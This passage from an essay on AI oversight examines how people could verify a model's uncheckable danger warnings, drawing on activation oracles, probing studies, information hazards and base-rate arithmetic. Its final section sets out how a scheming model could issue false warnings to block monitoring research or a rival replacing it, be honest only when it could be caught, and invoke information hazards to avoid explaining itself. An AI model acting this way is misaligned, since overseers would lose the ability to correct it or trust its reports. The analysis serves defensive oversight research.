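The oracles are also unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that they are often wrong and give an answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to disprove, and that they make up details when pressed for them. An oracle can also appear to reveal what a model is thinking when it has only reconstructed the nearby text and answered from that. If an oracle did this with the generator, its answer would reflect its own assessment of the plans, not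 GPT-N's.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training, mainly by using better questions. The answers became more specific, but the oracles became only marginally more capable. They also found that some oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test, this left an oracle's accuracy at 50%, no better than guessing. But 83% of the time, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability on a question where "Yes" was correct than on one where it was incorrect. An overseer who asked an oracle whether GPT-N thought the generator was dangerous might get the answer "No" and miss a useful signal in the probabilities.

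Answers are more trustworthy when repeated attempts at the same question agree. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases had an answer left. Out of 1,000 secret words, the overseer would get about 183 right answers with the filter, compared with 466 without it. An alarm that passed the filter would therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but the absence of one would be very weak evidence that there was no hazard.

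*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to train without questions and answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. People don't have to know what the activation means, so their mistakes don't affect that stage of training. But a description could be good enough for rebuilding the activation and still be wrong or unclear to a reader, so somebody would have to check it in other ways.

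### Eight categories of hidden danger

Investigators can also search a model's internals for danger without asking it anything. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older family of small models. They gave one copy of each model ordinary safety training, and trained another copy on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies refused nearly all harmful requests on a standard test, so an overseer who saw only their answers would have thought them about equally safe.

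To examine the refusals, the researchers translated each model's activations into the 20 words they most strongly suggested at that point. A judge model selected the words relevant to the request, then identified those that named a harmful goal or a way of achieving it. At all three sizes, the copies previously trained on harmful examples had more of these harmful words on average. In one example, a model refused a request while "phishing" was among the words decoded from its activations. After the researchers trained it on 200 more harmful examples, it used that word in an unsafe answer to the same request.

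The difference was small, averaging at most about 0.1 extra words out of 20 across the layers the researchers chose to compare. But when the researchers gave both kinds of copy the same new harmful training, the copies with earlier harmful training became unsafe faster, which suggests the method had detected something real.

The list of 20 words can include anything in the model's vocabulary, so "bomb" could appear while GPT-N was designing a household generator. The restriction comes from how the researchers chose the requests and sorted the words. They chose eight categories of harm before seeing the results, including physical harm, privacy abuse and economic wrongdoing, and tested 100 requests in each. A request for cheap electricity fits none of these categories, so nobody would have run the test on it.

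If somebody did, the judge would have to recognize the connection between "bomb" and the generator to decide whether the term was relevant. People checked a sample of 700 of the judge's relevance decisions and agreed with most of them, including 107 of the 110 that involved an explicit hazard term. That is good evidence that the judge recognizes dangers as people do, but to recognize a novel hazard it would have to do better than people.

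*DANGERLENS* also focuses on what a model could use to cause harm. It separately counted words that showed a model recognizing a hazard, as a control. Those words would matter more to an overseer looking for hazards the model noticed but didn't mention, especially if they appeared while the model was working on a request that everyone thought was safe.

### The experiment that would come closest

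These results are better than ARC's worst case. Strong models corrected some of their teachers' mistakes, probes trained on easy questions worked on harder ones where the model gave false answers, and honesty training on unrelated subjects led models to state censored facts. If training usually produced evaluation simulators, most of these attempts should have failed. But every method missed a substantial share of the model's knowledge or left some false answers in place, which is a serious weakness when a single missed warning could be disastrous.

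In each of these successes, people also knew what to look for, because they already knew the hidden fact or at least what type of fact it was. They would not have that advantage with a novel hazard. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that hidden knowledge was too easy to elicit from earlier test models for success to prove much. The evidence that elicitation works is therefore strongest when a model fails to mention a danger people could have named, and weak when no one has imagined the danger.

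A better experiment would ask questions that nobody can answer yet but that somebody can answer later. Software makes this possible, because models have found flaws that experts missed for decades, and a test can confirm such a flaw within minutes. Researchers would train a model to review programs using human reviewers' verdicts, including only verdicts known to be right. They would then ask it about programs that the reviewers had approved and that had no known flaws, and seal its answers. After that, they would have a different model attack the same programs, and would use standard tools to confirm any flaws it found.

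Suppose the attacks revealed serious flaws in 200 of the approved programs. An evaluation simulator would have approved nearly all 200, as the reviewers did. If the trained model had objected to 150 of them, its honesty would have extended well beyond what its teachers could check. The researchers would also need to search thoroughly for flaws in some of the other programs it objected to, to check that it wasn't objecting to almost everything.

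If the model had approved most of the flawed programs, it might have been imitating the reviewers or have missed the flaws. To find out which, the researchers could give the same programs to a copy of the model from before the review training. If the earlier copy reliably reported a flaw that the trained one didn't, training would have taught the model to leave that flaw out.

Most of the flaws would probably still be of familiar types, as in the Mythos search. A chemistry version would be slower but closer to the generator. Specialists would predict the results of safety tests that no laboratory had yet run, and a model trained on specialists' past verdicts would make its own predictions. The informative cases would be those where the specialists agreed with each other, the model disagreed, and a laboratory test later showed which prediction was right.

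## Can a warning that nobody can check be acted on?

Suppose GPT-N recognizes that the garage generator can become a bomb and warns the narrator before the plans go online. He shows the plans to several physicists, and none finds anything wrong. He must either give up a source of cheap, clean power because of GPT-N's warning alone, or publish the plans and hope the physicists are right.

Nobody can test the claim directly without building the bomb. The narrator also doesn't know how many harmless designs GPT-N would have called dangerous. If he asks for a full explanation, he may get instructions for a weapon.

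### Checking a danger without causing it

An overseer who hears about a software flaw can copy the program onto an isolated computer and run the attack to see whether it works. If the report is wrong, the test has wasted only an afternoon. With the generator, an overseer could test a single component or a small sample of material, but would then need a theory to judge the whole device from those results, and the model and the physicists disagree about that theory.

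Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a danger of this kind. Edward Teller's early calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air. His colleague Hans Bethe "didn't believe it from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in the calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Before the first nuclear test, further calculations convinced the physicists that the atmosphere was safe.

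Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in 1946. They asked whether a mass of very hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions faster than it radiated energy away. When they didn't know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other far more readily than seemed likely. Even so, they concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because radiation always carried away more energy than the reactions produced. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces their summary.

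Overseers could use the same method on some of a model's warnings. If they exaggerate every uncertain quantity and disaster still doesn't follow, they can dismiss the alarm with some confidence. But if disaster does follow, they learn only that they can't rule it out. The method also requires a known mechanism. Teller's colleagues knew which reaction to worry about, but a physicist told only that the generator is "dangerous" doesn't know which quantities to exaggerate.

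Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted more work on the question, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Theory could settle the matter because other physicists could follow the argument. Bethe understood the physics well enough to find the weak points in Teller's calculations, but there may be nobody who can do the same for a superhuman model.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

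On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, mostly written by an unreleased model whose reasoning mathematicians struggled to follow. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human reviewers have to check the rest.

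OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated both the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that all three came from a group without Lean proofs.

Human review is slow even when the reviewers are experts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected the community to take time to accept the results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague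 who found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. When the same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it called at least one of the major results "a serious hallucination." One can't tell from that verdict alone whether the proof is wrong or the older model couldn't follow it. An overseer who asked a weaker model to check GPT-N's warning would have the same problem.

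A model could in principle attach a Lean proof to a warning, but this might take a great deal of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an OpenAI model's solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős took up 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was that long mainly because the proof used an advanced result that nobody had yet put into Lean. For a warning about the generator, somebody would also have to describe the generator in equations. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from those equations, but not that they accurately describe the actual machine in the garage.

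A checked conclusion can also come with a faulty explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT produced a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. The researchers found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times.

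An overseer deciding whether to publish the generator plans could accept such a mismatch, because the decision depends on whether the bomb is possible. An engineer trying to redesign the generator so that it couldn't become a bomb would also need the explanation to be correct.

Mistakes in mathematics are also less likely to hurt people. OpenAI published results that it knew might contain errors and promised to correct them, and the three withdrawn manuscripts caused no physical harm. A developer can't publish the generator plans and promise to correct any errors later.

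### How many warnings would be right

If dangerous projects are rare, even a very accurate model will be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that people ask a model to review 100,000 projects, of which 10 are dangerous. The model catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It gives 9 true warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of warnings that are right is

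9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

A physicist who dismissed every warning would be right more than 99% of the time, and would let nine disasters through.

Even if the model caught all 10 dangerous projects, only about 1% of its warnings would be right. But if it wrongly flagged 0.01% of the harmless projects instead of 1%, it would give about 10 false warnings along with the 9 true ones, and 47% would be right. People could investigate all 19 flagged projects thoroughly.

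That result depends on how common dangerous projects are, which nobody knows for novel hazards. If only 1 of the 100,000 projects were dangerous, about 8% of the warnings would be right on average, even at the lower false-alarm rate.

A developer could ask a second model to review the 1,009 flagged projects. If the second model had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 true warnings and only 10 of the false ones. About 45% of the confirmed warnings would then be right. But a second copy of the same model would probably repeat most of the false alarms, so the developer would learn almost nothing from its review.

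Even a warning with a 0.9% chance of being right may be worth obeying. Let *L* be the harm that a dangerous project would do and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Obeying all the warnings is worthwhile if

9*L* > 1,000*C*,

which means that *L* must be more than about 111 times *C*. A bomb that anyone can build at home would easily meet that condition if the alternative were losing a slightly better heater. The narrator's generator is a harder case, because it would give the whole world cheap, clean power, and *C* would be enormous if the warning were false.

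The developer could also delay a project instead of cancelling it. If a delay costs a hundredth as much as cancellation, it is worthwhile as long as the harm is at least slightly greater than the cost of cancelling. But this assumes the delay prevents the disaster. If the physicists still saw nothing wrong after six months, the narrator would face the same choice again.

Obeying the warnings would also produce very little evidence that they were right. Suppose the developer stops all 1,009 flagged projects, including the nine dangerous ones. The public sees more than a thousand cancelled projects and one disaster, caused by the dangerous project that the model missed. People might well switch the system off, although it had prevented nine disasters. Similarly, if manufacturers had given up CFCs in 1930 on a model's advice, nobody would have seen the damage to the ozone layer that they had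 prevented.

### When the explanation is dangerous

Explaining a warning is the obvious way to make it more convincing, but the explanation may be dangerous too. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom thought such risks are easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical threats.

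*Types of information hazards* sets out Bostrom's categories, several of which apply to the generator. Detailed plans for a thermonuclear weapon are a data hazard. The idea that a household generator can become a bomb is an idea hazard, even without details, because a would-be bomb maker would learn from it where to look. If the plans were already online, a public warning about them would be an attention hazard, because it would draw attention to them.

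An overseer therefore has to trade persuasiveness against safety. The argument most likely to convince a skeptical physicist is a complete chain of steps from generator to bomb, which is close to instructions for building one. A single word such as "dangerous" reveals much less, but the physicist has no reason to believe it. The proposal to help only users who understand what their request could lead to has the same problem, since the model would have to explain the bomb to everyone who asked for a generator.

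Secrecy has costs too. The entry on information hazards at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage as an example, but also cautions against controlling information too tightly.

The most secretive option is for the model to refuse without giving reasons. Someone could still learn a little about the danger by requesting many slightly different generators and seeing which ones the model refused. The bigger problem is that users can't tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one. If fewer than 1 in 100 refusals were justified, many users would reasonably stop trusting the model and try a competitor's.

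A model could instead explain the danger to a small group of vetted experts. OpenAI did something similar with a proof in October 2026, although its concern was correctness rather than danger. The company said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reported that the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. In the meantime, other mathematicians could not judge the claim.

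A larger group would be more likely to include someone who understood the argument, but also more likely to leak it. If each of *n* members independently has a probability *q* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, a group of five has about a 5% chance of a leak and a group of 50 has about a 40% chance. For a danger this serious, I would start with the smaller group, but five physicists who can't follow the model's argument would be no more help than the ones the narrator already asked.

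The group could also delay publication until people have a defence, which is sensible if someone can build one in time. The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria could publish openly because nobody would be able to make the organism for at least a decade. Publishing the generator plans would leave no such time to build a defence, since the narrator already has a working device in his garage.

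### Why software is easier

Software developers already combine private warnings with delayed publication, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the program's maintainers and gives them time to fix it. The details become public later, ideally after most users have installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues followed this practice with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

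In 2026, developers restricted access to models such as GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Mythos 5.2 for a similar reason. These restrictions can give defenders a head start without anyone having to predict every attack the models could find.

Coordinated disclosure works well when the finder can demonstrate the flaw, a known group can fix it, and users can install the fix quickly. Even then, fixes can be slow, as the backlog of Mythos Preview's findings showed.

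Most dangers in biology don't meet these conditions. Nobody maintains the human immune system or can send everyone an update for it. A vaccine or treatment may take years to develop, if one is possible at all, so publishing the details after a few months, as security researchers do, could expose people to a threat they have no defense against. Testing whether an organism is dangerous could also require making it.

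The comparison holds better for some biological safeguards, such as DNA-screening software, which suppliers can update. But if a model warned of a biological hazard that no expert recognized, the suppliers wouldn't know what to screen for without the model's explanation.

The generator resembles biology in this respect, because nobody can change the physics that makes the bomb possible. The only remedy would be to build a different generator, if the model could design one and people had some reason to believe it was safer.

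### A model that can block anything

So far GPT-N has been honest. But if people obey its warnings without checking them, it can stop any project by calling the project dangerous. A model with its own goals might block research into better ways of monitoring it, or development of a rival that would replace it. It could then decline to explain, on the grounds that the explanation was an information hazard. People could not tell this from a sincere warning about a bomb.

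A model could give false warnings without scheming. If it earned more reward for raising alarms, it might learn to block harmless projects even if it had no goals involving those projects, much as some of Kenton and colleagues' critic models learned to attack correct solutions. The people who control a model could also misuse it, for example by having it object to a competitor's products.

People can judge a model by its record. They can't check its warning about the generator, but they can check thousands of its other warnings about software, chemicals or bridges. Claude Mythos Preview already has a good record in software. An overseer should give more weight to a warning from a model with a long, accurate record in a field than to one from a model that has never been right.

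To be useful, such a record has to include the failures, because nobody could estimate a model's false-alarm rate from a list of its best warnings. A similar issue has come up in mathematics. OpenAI's model tried roughly 4,000 problems to produce its results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, Infobae reported.

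Even a complete record has a serious limit, because a model may be able to distinguish the warnings people can check from those they can't. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would give false warnings when they served its goals. If such a model would always be honest when someone could catch it, its record would look exactly like an honest model's, and the overseer's estimate should still be 5% after a million accurate warnings about software. If a dishonest model had a 50% chance of being caught by then, a clean record would reduce the estimate to about 2.6%.

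The record is therefore better evidence of a model's competence than of its motives. Overseers could learn more by testing the model on warnings that seem impossible to check but aren't, such as a prediction about a chemical that a laboratory has secretly tested. A model that couldn't tell these warnings from ones that really can't be checked would have to be honest in both cases to keep its record clean. Such tests would be hard to design for a very capable model, which might recognize a test that the overseers thought was well hidden.

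Overseers could also limit the effect of a false warning. They could let a warning delay a project but require people to decide whether to cancel it. They could also have a differently trained model review the same plans without seeing the first model's answer. Or they could allow the model only 20 objections for every 100,000 projects, so that it had to save them for the cases it rated worst and people had time to investigate each one. But a cap would do little to keep a model from using a false warning to stop a single project.
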